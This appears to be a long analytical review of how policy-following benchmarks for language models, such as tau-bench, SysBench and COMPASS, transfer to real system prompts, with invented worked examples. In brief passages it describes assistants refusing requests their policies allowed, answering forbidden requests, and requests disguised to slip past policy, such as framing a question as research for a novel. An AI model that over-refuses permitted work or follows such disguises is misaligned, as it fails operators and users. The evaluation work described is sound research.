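# How far synthetic policy-following benchmarks for language models predict behaviour on production system prompts

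## What the benchmarks test and what a score could predict

Companies that build products on large language models steer the models with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user message. A system prompt may set a role, a tone or an output format. It usually also contains policies, which are natural-language rules about what the model must, may or must not do. The operator is the company or team that deploys the model and writes the prompt.

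The operator stands between the firm that trained the model and the people who use the product. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names the same three parties: Anthropic, the operators who build on its programming interface, and end users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which every instruction has an authority level and the model should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. The model should therefore follow a hotel's rule against waiving a fee even when a guest asks it to waive the fee, as long as the rule is within the limits set by the model's developer.

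A policy-following benchmark is a fixed set of policies, requests and correct outcomes that researchers use to score and compare many models. Most such benchmarks are synthetic, meaning that researchers or a model wrote the policies and requests for the test, even if they worked from real material. A production system prompt is one used in a live product or service. Transfer is the degree to which a result on the synthetic benchmark holds on the production prompt. Operators care about transfer because they can look up a benchmark score before anyone has run the model on their own instructions.

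### One test item from policy to verdict

In an invented example, a researcher writes a short policy for a fictional hotel chain. Under the policy, guests may cancel free of charge until 48 hours before check-in. After that, the assistant charges one night and may not waive the charge. Before cancelling, it must state the charge and get the guest's agreement. The researcher then writes a request from a guest whose check-in is 30 hours away. She says the airline has cancelled her flight, wants to drop the booking, and assumes there will be no fee because none of this is her fault. The model can call a function that cancels a booking and records a charge. The answer key, the benchmark's record of what counts as correct, contains one cancelled booking and one night charged.

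If the model sympathises with the guest, cancels her booking and charges nothing, the database differs from the answer key and the model fails. If it cancels at once, charges one night and tells her afterwards, the database matches and the model passes, even though it never asked for her agreement. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who score customer-service agents this way in *τ-bench*, acknowledge that a full reward may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful conversation. A second language model, used to read the conversation and judge whether the reply complied, might notice the missing agreement. But it can also misread the policy, and answer keys are sometimes wrong.

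### From format rules to service agents

The early tests used rules that a short program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of instruction, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. GPT-4 obeyed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts and the smaller PaLM 2 S in 43.1%. The instructions were in the user's message, with no operator involved, and the paper listed closer ties to real applications as future work. Later tests, including FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench (listed in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, 2026), made the constraints more varied and combined them. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) moved the rules into the system prompt. Annotators chose 500 system prompts from online logs, rewrote them, and attached five user turns to each. A language model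 then checked the replies against handwritten checklists. In 549 of the 2,500 turns, the user asks for something that contradicts the system prompt.

τ-bench, usually spelled tau-bench, dates from June 2024 and gave the model tools and a customer. A second language model plays the customer, while the model under test reads a shop's or an airline's policy and changes records through functions. OpenAI's gpt-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Those figures are history too: Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 81.3% and 87.3% on the same two domains. The successors are harder in different ways. Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, gave the customer tools as well, so that the agent has to talk a caller through a repair. With Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026 by the customer-service software company behind the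 whole family, the agent has to find its policy among 698 banking documents; the best model at launch completed about 25% of the tasks, and 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, go a step further back and have a model build the service agent itself from handbooks, transcripts, spreadsheets and a simulated client. The agents from the best configuration passed 23.9% of the test conversations, against 82.2% for a reference that experts wrote.

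### What the percentage counts

What a score can predict depends on what it is a percentage of. Qin and colleagues report three figures for GPT-4o on the same conversations. The model satisfied 87.1% of the individual constraints, and it satisfied every relevant constraint at once in 76.4% of its replies. The third figure, 54.4%, is the average share of a five-turn conversation that it completed before its first breach, or about 2.7 turns. The 76.4% figure is most relevant to an operator whose customers ask one question each, and the 54.4% figure to one whose customers have long conversations.

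Yao and colleagues added a measure of consistency, pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. They estimate it for each task by running n trials and taking the fraction of all possible sets of k trials in which every trial succeeded. The published figure is the average over tasks. For gpt-4o on the retail tasks, pass^k fell from about 61% at k = 1 to about 25% at k = 8.

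That drop is smaller than it would be if every task were equally hard. With a 61% chance of success on every task, the model would succeed eight times in a row only about 2% of the time (0.61 to the eighth power). It reaches 25% because it completes some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Its error rate in production therefore depends heavily on which kinds of request it receives.

### Rate, ranking and kinds of failure

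An operator might use a score to predict a rate (how often the model will err), a ranking (which candidate model will err least) or the failure types (which kinds of error will occur). A score can predict one of these accurately without predicting the others. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Errors on the benchmark | Errors in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 11% |
| B | 7% | 16% |
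| C | 9% | 19% |
| D | 14% | 31% |
| E | 20% | 38% |

The order is the same in both columns, so an operator who picks Model A from the benchmark makes the right choice. But an operator who relies on Model A's benchmark rate will plan for 400 faulty conversations in every 10,000 and get 1,100. No single correction factor would fix the estimates for every model, because the deployment rate is 2.75 times the benchmark rate for Model A and 1.9 times for Model E. Researchers often summarise agreement between two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Here it is 1, and it would still be 1 if every deployment figure doubled. A high rank correlation is therefore a good reason to use a benchmark to choose between models, but it isn't evidence that the benchmark's percentages will match those in deployment.

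The table also doesn't show the types of failure. Model A's 4% on the benchmark might consist of refusals where the policy allowed the request, and its 11% in deployment might consist of refunds that nobody authorised. The hotel would need different safeguards for each, such as a cap in the booking software for the refunds and a clearer prompt or an easy route to a human for the refusals. A benchmark can reveal only the kinds of failure that its policies give a model the chance to commit. If none of its items requires the guest's agreement, its scores don't measure how often a model acts without it.

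### The traffic mix

Part of the gap between the two columns can arise without any change in how the model behaves. Sort all requests into types, so that each request belongs to exactly one, and write w for a type's share of traffic and e for the model's error rate on it. The expected error rate is

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

The same formula gives the benchmark score when the benchmark's shares replace the traffic shares. The example below applies it to the fictional hotel chain and two candidate models, again with invented numbers. A composed request is one to which two or more policies apply, and "late cancellations" covers only requests that are not composed.

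| Request type | Share of traffic | Share of benchmark | Errors, Model P | Errors, Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the hotel | 70% | 25% | 1% | 4% |
| Ordinary booking changes | 20% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Late cancellations | 8% | 25% | 20% | 12% |
| Composed requests | 2% | 25% | 40% | 20% |

Model P's error rate in live traffic is 0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.08 × 20% + 0.02 × 40% = 4.1%. On the benchmark, where the shares are equal, it is 16.5%. Model Q's error rate is 5.2% in traffic and 10.3% on the benchmark. The benchmark therefore overstates both rates and reverses the ranking. Model Q has the lower error rate on the benchmark because it is better at the hard cases, but Model P makes fewer mistakes at the hotel because it is better at the easy questions that make up most of the traffic.

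Model P may still be the wrong choice for the hotel. Late cancellations and composed requests make up a tenth of the hotel's traffic but produce well over half of Model P's errors, and those are the errors that cost money. An operator can account for this by multiplying each term in the formula by the cost of that type of mistake.

It makes sense for benchmarks to over-represent hard cases, since a test full of easy ones would barely separate the models. In SysBench, the user contradicts the system message in 22% of turns. Some products will never reach that share, and a service under constant attack might exceed it.

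The difference between a model's deployment and benchmark error rates has two parts, each summed over request types. The mix part is the difference between a type's traffic share and its benchmark share, times its benchmark error rate. The behaviour part is the type's traffic share times the difference between its deployment and benchmark error rates. An operator with request logs and a benchmark that reports results by type can calculate the mix part and remove it. The operator cannot calculate the behaviour part from the benchmark alone, because it depends on how much harder or easier a request such as a late cancellation is under the hotel's real prompt than in the test.

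The formula also needs a list of types that covers the traffic. OpenAI writes that real usage of its models has a long tail of contexts and edge cases that show up only at scale. If the benchmark omits a type, that type still has a share of the traffic but no measured error rate, and leaving its term out of the sum means assuming that the model never errs on it.

### Construct validity and external validity

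Social scientists distinguish two kinds of validity that matter here. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity is whether its result holds for other people, materials or settings. Transfer to a production prompt is a question of external validity, but construct validity affects it. If a policy-following benchmark actually measures the ability to read long text or do arithmetic, any transfer will come from those abilities rather than from policy-following.

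There is now fairly broad evidence on construct validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and 39 of safety concepts such as refusal or bias. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, ranked the models on each benchmark, and computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. They excluded four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four whose rankings depended on output formatting, leaving 48.

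Benchmarks with the same label should rank models similarly if they measure the same thing. Capability benchmarks mostly did, though rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with those on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. Safety benchmarks often did not. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, correlations between benchmarks were frequently near zero or negative. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This may be because a model can get its items wrong through either prejudice or poor reasoning. For example, one item says that Maria and John both go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell, but a model with either problem may answer "John".

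Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared label did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 when both were analysed together). When they distinguished only between tests with an automatic judge and all others, the effect of the label disappeared.

How far this carries over to policy-following is a judgement call. All 56 benchmarks consist of single-turn tasks, so none resembles tau-bench, and none of the study's eleven labels is policy-following. The team also warns that tests of a safety concept may agree weakly because the concept has many sides, even if every test is well made. Still, policy-following looks more like refusal than like arithmetic, because what counts as correct depends on the setting. IFEval scores responses with programs, SysBench with a judge, and tau-bench mainly by checking the state of a database.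 The three could well rank the same models differently, so two leaderboards labelled "instruction following" may not measure the same ability.

Desai and colleagues did not separate out general ability, which may raise a strong model's score on almost every benchmark. If a policy benchmark mostly measures general ability, it is mislabelled but can still be useful. It will probably predict correctly that a strong model will do better than a weak one on the hotel's prompt. It will help much less with choosing between two strong models at similar prices, which is the choice operators more often face.

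The Japanese version of tau-bench bears on external validity because it shows that a small change to a benchmark can change how models rank. Yano and colleagues translated all 114 tasks in the telecom domain and replaced the American names and prices with Japanese ones. GLM-5.2 scored 98.2% in both languages, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 92.7% in English to 64.6% in Japanese, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 85.1% to 90.9%. As a result, gpt-oss-120b went from 7.6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 points behind it.

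Language may not be the only cause, because J-tau also uses a different model from tau-bench to play the customer. J-tau also kept an instruction from the original prompt to produce output in JSON, a structured data format, which led some models to send customers raw data strings, more often in Japanese than in English. This second explanation offers operators little reassurance, because it is easy to leave stray formatting instructions in any prompt. Both versions are also synthetic and share one set of policies in translation, whereas moving to a production prompt changes the policies, tools and customers as well.

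## What production system prompts contain

Few companies publish the system prompts behind their products, so most of what outsiders know about real prompts comes from leaks. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) merges four collections of prompts that volunteers maintain online. Removing files that were not prompts left 407 prompts from 62 vendors (companies that sell AI products such as chat assistants and coding tools). Anthropic published 31 of these itself. The other 376 are leaks or reconstructions, and outsiders can't confirm that they are complete, accurate or correctly dated.

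Anthropic and OpenAI account for 210 of the 407 files, so the collection is less varied than one would expect from the number of vendors. Patsakis and colleagues compared the five-word sequences in each vendor's files and found 29 groups of near-duplicates, covering 66 files. They kept the duplicates because two collectors independently capturing the same text is some evidence that it is genuine. The other 341 files have no such evidence.

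### Length

A single coder read the files and assigned each to one of six product types.

| Product type | Files | Mean words | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 155 | 5,630 | 7,114 |
| Coding agents | 108 | 3,878 | 4,975 |
| Narrow or embedded assistants | 99 | 1,368 | 2,218 |
| Autonomous agents | 22 | 4,590 | 6,906 |
| App builders | 18 | 7,153 | 12,219 |
| Search and research assistants | 5 | 989 | 345 |

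In every row but the last, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Word counts can't be negative, so a few very long files must be raising the averages, and a typical chat assistant's prompt is probably well short of 5,630 words. The row for narrow assistants includes fragments that vendors add to a chat prompt, such as instructions for voice mode, so it isn't a good stand-in for the complete prompt of a small company's assistant.

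### What the words are about

Patsakis and colleagues measured content by splitting each prompt into blocks of about a paragraph. A program compared each block with keyword patterns for several categories and counted all its words towards the category with the strongest match. By this count, 58.0% of the words concern tools and protocol, such as when and how the model should call a function. Formatting and style take up 12.4%, memory and context 7.4%, safety policy 5.4%, the assistant's identity 2.9%, and legal and intellectual-property matters 2.1%. Most of the remainder fell into a catch-all category. In prompts for coding agents and autonomous agents, tools and protocol take up more than 80%.

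The most strongly worded lines have a similar distribution. Of the 4,725 lines with markers such as NEVER or MUST NOT, 639 concern tool protocol, 478 concern file editing and code safety, 121 concern copyright, and 56 concern harmful content.

The percentages are rough. The team checked the program on 48 blocks, and it was right on 35. It was right on only four of six blocks for tools and four of six for safety policy, and the check relied on keyword scoring instead of human readers. If a third of the words in the tools category belonged elsewhere, its share would fall from 58% to about 39%, which is still three times the share for formatting. The finding that tool instructions dominate these files therefore looks fairly safe, but the true share for safety policy could easily be half or double the 5.4%. A separate readability test is consistent with the finding on tools, because the share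 of difficult words falls from roughly 30% in short prompts to 15% in the longest, as expected if most of the extra length is plain, repetitive tool text.

Counting whole blocks can also hide policies. Suppose a paragraph explains how to call a refund function and ends with a one-sentence policy on who may receive a refund. The program counts the whole paragraph as tool text. The 58% therefore includes an unknown number of rules of the kind that tau-bench tests, and Patsakis and colleagues point out that a single sentence can be decisive.

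### Published prompts and leaked prompts

Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts with its release notes. Patsakis and colleagues were able to compare the published prompt with a leaked one for five models (Fable 5, Sonnet 4.6 and three versions of Opus).

| Average over five pairs | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share on tools and protocol | 17.1% | 57.2% |
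| Share on safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |

In four of the pairs, between 76% and 94% of the five-word sequences in the published text also appear in the leaked file. The leaked files therefore seem to contain most of the published prompt plus about 17,000 more words. For Sonnet 4.6 the overlap is only 38%, so that pair may not be a true match.

Multiplying the average lengths by the average shares gives roughly 1,100 words of safety policy in a published prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one. For text on tools, the figures are about 500 and 11,600 words. The leaked prompts therefore contain somewhat more safety text than the published ones, along with a great deal of other material.

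Published prompts are the easiest real examples for researchers to imitate. A benchmark that copied their proportions would devote about a third of its policy text to safety and a sixth to tools. Many of its items would test whether the model refuses when it should, but few would test whether it calls functions in the right order, asks for approval before an irreversible step or uses the right source for a fact. Requests that depend on those rules would therefore count little or not at all toward the score. The model would also find each rule in a 3,000-word document instead of a 20,000-word one.

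The leaked proportions wouldn't give the right weights either, because how much of the text a topic takes up doesn't show how often requests involve it. All five pairs also come from one vendor, and no other vendor in the collections publishes a comparable archive.

Some of the gap may depend on what counts as the prompt. Developers can describe a tool in the text of the system prompt or in a separate field that is also passed to the model. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) compared two versions of the prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that many tool definitions had moved from the text to the separate field. Their share of the prompt fell from 35% to 13%. The model may still receive the same information, so an operator comparing a benchmark with its own prompt should count the tool descriptions in both.

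### Opposed instructions

Long prompts often contain opposing instructions. Patsakis and colleagues searched each of the 407 files for pairs of opposed phrases. They found language calling for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 files, a ban on lists together with a requirement for lists, tables or similar formatting in 116, and instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them in 85.

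They warn that these flags do not prove a contradiction. For example, the fictional hotel's prompt might include instructions to ask a guest which booking she means if she has several, and not to ask for her name if she has logged in. A keyword search could flag this pair, but a model can follow both instructions. Someone has to read the two together to tell whether they ever apply to the same request.

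Mason compared Claude Code's system prompt with those of two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. He took all three from software that the companies distribute publicly, so their origin is much more certain than that of leaked prompts. The Claude Code prompt had 1,490 lines, against 298 for Codex and 245 for Gemini. He divided the Claude Code prompt into 56 blocks, labelled each by topic and as a mandate, prohibition, guidance or information, and looked for pairs that interfered with each other.

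Mason found 21 problems in the Claude Code prompt. Thirteen were repetitions, where the same rule appears in two or three places with slightly different wording. Two were unclear priorities, and two were unstated dependencies. The four most serious were direct contradictions about a to-do list tool. A general section requires the model always to use it, while the instructions for saving and submitting code forbid it. Mason thinks different teams wrote these parts at different times. Even if the narrower rule is meant as an exception, the "always" in the broader rule is misleading, and the model has to work out which rule to follow.

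One person labelled these 21 patterns in one prompt, and no second reader checked the labels. *Arbiter* also reports 152 findings from language models that Mason asked to read the three prompts and note anything interesting. These findings deserve less weight because he stated in an October 2026 correction that he had recorded no human verdict on any of them. Some are still easy to check by reading the prompts. For example, the Gemini prompt requires a sentence of explanation before every tool call but also bans narrating routine tool use. Mason assembled that prompt himself with every optional feature switched on, so some users may never have received both instructions together.

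All three prompts contain instructions to carry on until the task is complete and instructions to check with the user when the task is unclear. This tension is probably intentional, since a useful agent has to do both and its operator wants it to judge which the situation calls for. The same may be true of many of the 85 files that both request and forbid clarifying questions. In a synthetic benchmark, such a pair of instructions would make it hard to write an answer key, which gives researchers a reason to leave them out.

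### Whether the tensions affect behaviour

Patsakis and colleagues studied only text, and they leave open whether the differences they measured change what a deployed model does. *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) reports a small experiment on this question, which used the same Claude Code prompt and removed 22 of its 56 blocks one at a time. Each of the 22 blocks had a matching test request, and the score was the model's average adherence across those requests. If the blocks interfered with each other, removing some of them should have raised the score. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and the English prompt, removing any one of the 22 blocks lowered the score. When a machine-translated Spanish version replaced the English text, most of the removals raised it.

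One request tested the rule against using the to-do tool while saving code, which is one side of the contradictions described above. With the English prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.00 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00. With a Mandarin translation, the results were reversed. The same contradiction can therefore be harmless for one model and make another fail every time. If that holds more widely, a benchmark with only consistent policies could rank models wrongly for an operator whose prompt contains contradictions.

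Mason's study is weak evidence for a general claim. Mason used one prompt, ran each request only three times, and sometimes had the model under test judge its own replies. Both models tested are also well behind current models.

### Changes between releases

Operators keep editing their system prompts, whereas a benchmark keeps its policies fixed so that scores from different months are comparable. Anthropic's release notes give the most reliable record of these edits because the dates are certain. Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed between consecutive published prompts for Anthropic's Sonnet models. Average net growth was 362 words, so each release added about 840 words and removed about 480 on average. The figures for Opus are similar. A series of leaked Claude prompts shows more than ten times as much change per step, but the team treats this as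 a sign that the leaks are inconsistent rather than as a record of Anthropic's edits.

Small edits can reverse a rule. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) found that Anthropic's published prompt at first allowed some creative writing with sexual or violent themes, then within months ruled out graphic content of that kind. In July 2025 xAI deleted a line that encouraged its Grok assistant to make politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and added a similar line three days later. Such edits change the correct answer to some requests even when the model stays the same, so an operator who had tested Grok on the first version would have had to rewrite part of the answer key twice in a week.

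Other revisions change the structure. Mason compared versions 2.1.50 and 2.1.71 of Claude Code's prompt and found that an undivided text had become a document with 12 sections, a quarter of it a new part on memory. He also recorded 49 sessions over five days in March 2026 and found that, within a version, only details such as the date and the working folder changed between sessions. A test on a saved copy of a prompt should therefore remain relevant until the operator's next release, at least for a product managed this way.

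Repeated rules make revision riskier. The instruction to read a file before editing it appeared in three places in the Claude Code prompt, and the three agreed. If someone later changes one and forgets the others, the prompt will contradict itself. References to the outside world can go out of date even if nobody edits the prompt. One 34,900-word Anthropic agent prompt in the leaked collection mentions 15 different model identifiers and six different web addresses.

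### Prompts at ordinary companies

Almost everything above comes from companies whose product is AI. Banks, clinics and shops have different reasons for writing a prompt, and there seems to be no public collection of their full prompts. Several studies offer partial views of these prompts.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 whose systems were in production or in a pilot. Finance and banking was among the most common fields, alongside technology and corporate services. In 52% of the deployed systems, the prompt was shorter than 500 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. This is under 400 words, a small fraction of the vendor averages. A few prompts exceeded 10,000 tokens. In interviews with 20 teams, the researchers learned that long prompts usually belong to agents that serve outside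 clients and need many safeguards.

Pan and colleagues relied on respondents' answers and didn't collect the prompts. Their sample probably over-represents people in their own professional networks. The answers date from 2025, and prompts may have grown longer since. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on monitoring data from more than a thousand of the software company's customers, found that the median customer's requests more than doubled in length within a year. In March 2026, system prompts made up an estimated 69% of the text these customers sent to models.

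That second figure is consistent with the survey. A model receives its system prompt again with every call, so even a 400-token prompt makes up 80% of the input when followed by a 100-token question. Datadog also added up the text from all calls, which gives the most weight to the customers that send the most. Its figure measures the share of traffic that consists of standing instructions, not the length or content of a typical prompt.

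Public code gives some idea of what production system prompts contain. For *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 prompts from Python programs on GitHub and used a language model to label the instructions. The average prompt contained 2.28 constraints, a category that includes rules about format and style. About 27% had none, nearly 14% had five or more, and the maximum was 155. Only 2.9% of all instructions were conditional. However, most of these prompts perform a single task, such as summarising a document, and Basmov and colleagues note that the dataset lacks closed-source and enterprise projects. They also excluded agents that use tools in a loop, which are the systems most likely to need elaborate policies.

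Of the 1,309 prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected, 1,107 belong to single-purpose chatbots, such as a German teacher for beginners. These average 2,841 characters, compared with 11,714 for the nine prompts from the vendor Anthropic. More than 40% of the text segments in the single-purpose prompts describe the assistant's role, compared with a little over 25% in the general-purpose ones. The single-purpose prompts are also about half as likely to include instructions about tools and the operating environment. Hobbyists wrote many of the prompts, so the collection does not show what banks or clinics use. Only two prompts come from a public agency, the US Veterans Administration, and they average 641 characters.

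An operator with a 300-word prompt for an internal assistant should therefore not assume that its prompt resembles those in the leaked collections. A benchmark with a short policy may be a closer match, at least in length. A bank whose agent deals with customers probably has a long prompt with many safeguards, as the interviews suggest. But much of that prompt is likely to cover accounts, complaints and the limits of staff authority, whereas a vendor's prompt has instructions for browsing the web or editing files.

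## How benchmark policies are written and what their authors claim

Researchers who build policy benchmarks have few real company prompts to work from, so they write the policies themselves, use a model or a program to generate them from a description of an industry, expand a few real rules, or adapt public documents. The choice of method affects what the benchmark can isolate and what it is likely to miss.

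Writing test cases by hand gives researchers the most control over each one. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) introduces PhantomPolicy, a set of 120 cases about company email and file sharing, all written by hand. Half are risky and half are safe controls, and each case isolates one kind of violation. When a model fails, the researchers know which rule it broke and can rule out most other explanations. But writing cases by hand is slow, so each kind of violation has only seven or eight, and these include only the difficulties their writers thought of.

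Language models can generate policies in large numbers. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 generated fictional companies, each in a different industry, with 882 rules in total. All 30 system prompts follow one template, so layout can't explain why a model does better at one company than at another. But a model asked for a bank's rules will probably write rules that would suit any bank. It has no access to the rule that one bank added after a lawsuit, or the promise that a sales team made to its largest customer.

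Expanding real rules is a compromise between using real policies and inventing them. *CompliBench* (2026), a test of automatic judges, starts from real guidelines for service agents, then adds synthetic guidelines and several types of violation for each. This keeps some of a real operator's concerns and lets the researchers decide which rule a conversation breaks, but it leaves out the rest of the document, where other clauses may qualify the rule. Close variants of the real rules also don't cover any new situations.

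When a benchmark uses public documents, anyone can check its answer key against the source, and the wording comes from people who weren't designing a test. Liu and colleagues used published policy material for a small additional test of three city chatbots. But organisations write such documents for customers, citizens or courts, and usually omit internal limits, such as the largest refund an assistant may approve. Researchers also have to turn the documents into instructions for a model. SysBench's annotators similarly rewrote the system prompts they had taken from online logs, which may well have removed repetitions and contradictions like those in Claude Code's prompt.

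### How COMPASS was built

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented eight organisations for *COMPASS* because they had little access to real company policies and chatbots. The eight are a carmaker, a city government, a bank, a healthcare provider, a travel site, a phone company, an education platform and a recruiter. Each has lists of allowed and denied topics. For example, the carmaker's assistant may explain published crash-test ratings but may not discuss other manufacturers.

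The team wrote the system prompts by hand from a single template, following the prompt-writing guides of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The carmaker's prompt has a role, lists of things to do and avoid, formatting rules, four sample exchanges, both policy lists and a company profile. It has no tool-calling instructions, which make up more than half the words in the leaked vendor prompts.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten plain requests for each policy, then discarded those that matched the wrong policy. It also turned forbidden requests into allowed ones that look forbidden. In one of these, a user says that a colleague has collapsed clutching their chest, but asks the healthcare provider only for the emergency unit's number and the right entrance for the ambulance. Qwen3-235B disguised forbidden requests, for instance by describing a rival's car without naming it or by presenting the question as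 research for a novel. GPT-5-mini checked the harder requests and later judged the tested models' replies.

| Request type | Requests | Share of the set | Correct replies, lowest to highest of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly allowed | 384 | 6% | 97.5–99.8% |
| Allowed, but worded to look forbidden | 2,177 | 37% | 79.7–96.6% |
| Plainly forbidden | 516 | 9% | 13.0–39.6% |
| Forbidden and disguised | 2,843 | 48% | 3.3–20.5% |

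A correct reply must keep to the policies. It must also answer substantively if the request is allowed and explicitly refuse if it is forbidden.

### What the COMPASS figures support

The third row shows only that GPT-5-mini judged the seven models to have given compliant refusals to between 13% and 40% of plainly forbidden requests under these eight prompts. GPT-5, which scored lowest, ran with its reasoning set to the minimum.

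The scoring rule may account for part of the result. Under the carmaker's prompt, the model should "politely redirect" customers who raise a prohibited topic. In one sample exchange, a customer asks how the company's electric sedan compares with a Tesla. The assistant says it can't make comparisons, lists the sedan's features and offers a test drive. GPT-5-mini must classify such a reply as either "accepted" or "refused", and its instructions include the policies and the reply but not the customer's question. If it chooses "accepted", the tested model is marked as failing even though it followed its prompt.

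In a variant run on five of the models, Choi and colleagues replaced the instruction to redirect with one to refuse immediately and give a customer-service number. Scores on plainly forbidden requests fell slightly for four models and rose by one point for the fifth, though they should have risen sharply if polite redirects had caused most of the failures. Human annotators also agreed with 95.4% of the judge's overall verdicts. So the models probably answered many questions they should have declined. The exact share is less certain, partly because the variant still allowed redirects when customers asked about competitors.

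Liu and colleagues checked each reply against a written list of what it should contain and avoid, and got very different numbers. Five newer models made errors on only 2.4% to 4.2% of requests that involved a single policy. Not all of those requests were forbidden, and the two papers also used different companies and models, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the scoring. Still, an operator who read only one of the papers would have a very different idea of how often an assistant breaks its rules from one who read only the other.

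Scores also vary a good deal within COMPASS. Of the seven models, Llama 3.3 scored highest on the city government's plainly forbidden requests, correctly refusing 30 of 60, and lowest on the bank's, correctly refusing 8 of 59. The ranking changed even though the same team built both organisations from the same template, so there is little reason to expect it to hold at a real bank. The ranking also changes with the type of request. Claude Sonnet 4 came fifth on plainly forbidden requests and first on disguised ones.

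Because Choi and colleagues break the results down by request type, an operator can weight them by its own mix of requests. Suppose that 2% of a company's requests are plainly forbidden and the rest plainly allowed. GPT-5's error rates of 0.2% on allowed requests and 87% on forbidden ones would then give an overall rate of about 1.9%, or about 4.5% if 5% of requests were forbidden. Both figures assume that GPT-5 would behave the same way under the company's prompt, which COMPASS can't establish.

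### Limits stated by three other benchmarks

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether an assistant admits that its answer is incomplete when access rules hide relevant documents from it. Each of the 72 tasks has six invented documents. In one task, the visible memos suggest that a company can proceed cautiously with an acquisition, but a restricted annex describes an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. The assistant can't read the annex but can read a note saying that restricted material exists. It should withhold its recommendation and report what is missing.

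Tallam argues that this failure can be measured only with invented documents, because the researcher must know the correct answer both with and without the hidden material. In a real company, a reviewer would first have to work out which documents should have counted. But invented documents lack the inconsistent names, messy formatting and uncertain authorship of real ones, so Tallam treats a strong result as evidence of competence on a "cleanly specified version of the problem".

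Tallam also warns that a model could learn the templates behind the tasks instead of the skill. The same worry applies to an experiment in COMPASS, in which Choi and colleagues trained on seven of their eight organisations and tested on the eighth, the phone company. The score on disguised forbidden requests rose from 0% to between 60% and 62%, and they suggest that policy-following skill may carry over to new fields. But all eight organisations share one prompt template and one set of disguises, so the training may mainly have taught the model to recognise the disguises.

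Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, test a rule engine that approves or blocks actions proposed by an AI agent, or sends them to a human for review. Their benchmark, GovernBench, has 60,000 cases that a program creates from a fixed grammar and labels with the correct decision. The engine decided 98.9% of them correctly, but much of this agreement arises because the answer key encodes the same rules about evidence and review that the engine enforces. Although the engine isn't a language model reading a prompt, any generated test can have this weakness. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues add that the generator can't reproduce the ambiguity, organisational politics or undocumented practices of real deployments.

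Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, studies the interfaces through which agents use tools. For example, if a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, the agent receives only a timeout and can't tell whether the payment failed. If it tries again, it may pay twice, but if it doesn't, a failed payment will remain unmade. Wang compared interfaces with and without features that address such problems, keeping the task, starting state, fault and model the same. Features such as protection against repeating a completed action reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points. Wang calls the purpose "mechanism identification" and states that the results don't measure how often these faults occur in production.

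### What the limits rule out

The stated limits fall into four groups, according to the conclusion that each one rules out.

| Source | Frequency in real use | Ranking of models | Other domains | Guarantee of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | None stated | None stated | Legal services, drug research and defence may differ | None stated |
| Tallam | None stated | No stable order across model families | Procurement, legal review and staff matters remain untested | No proof of robustness on live documents |
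| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues | Cases are not a sample from a real deployment | No universal superiority over other systems | Other organisations and jurisdictions need their own tests | No ruling on legal compliance |
| Wang | No estimate of how often faults occur | Not a leaderboard, and only three model families | Payment systems and cloud services, among others, remain untested | No promise of recovery from every fault |

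Liu and colleagues present their scores as evidence of broad difficulty rather than a fine-grained ranking, and they do not present their city chatbot results as an error rate for natural traffic.

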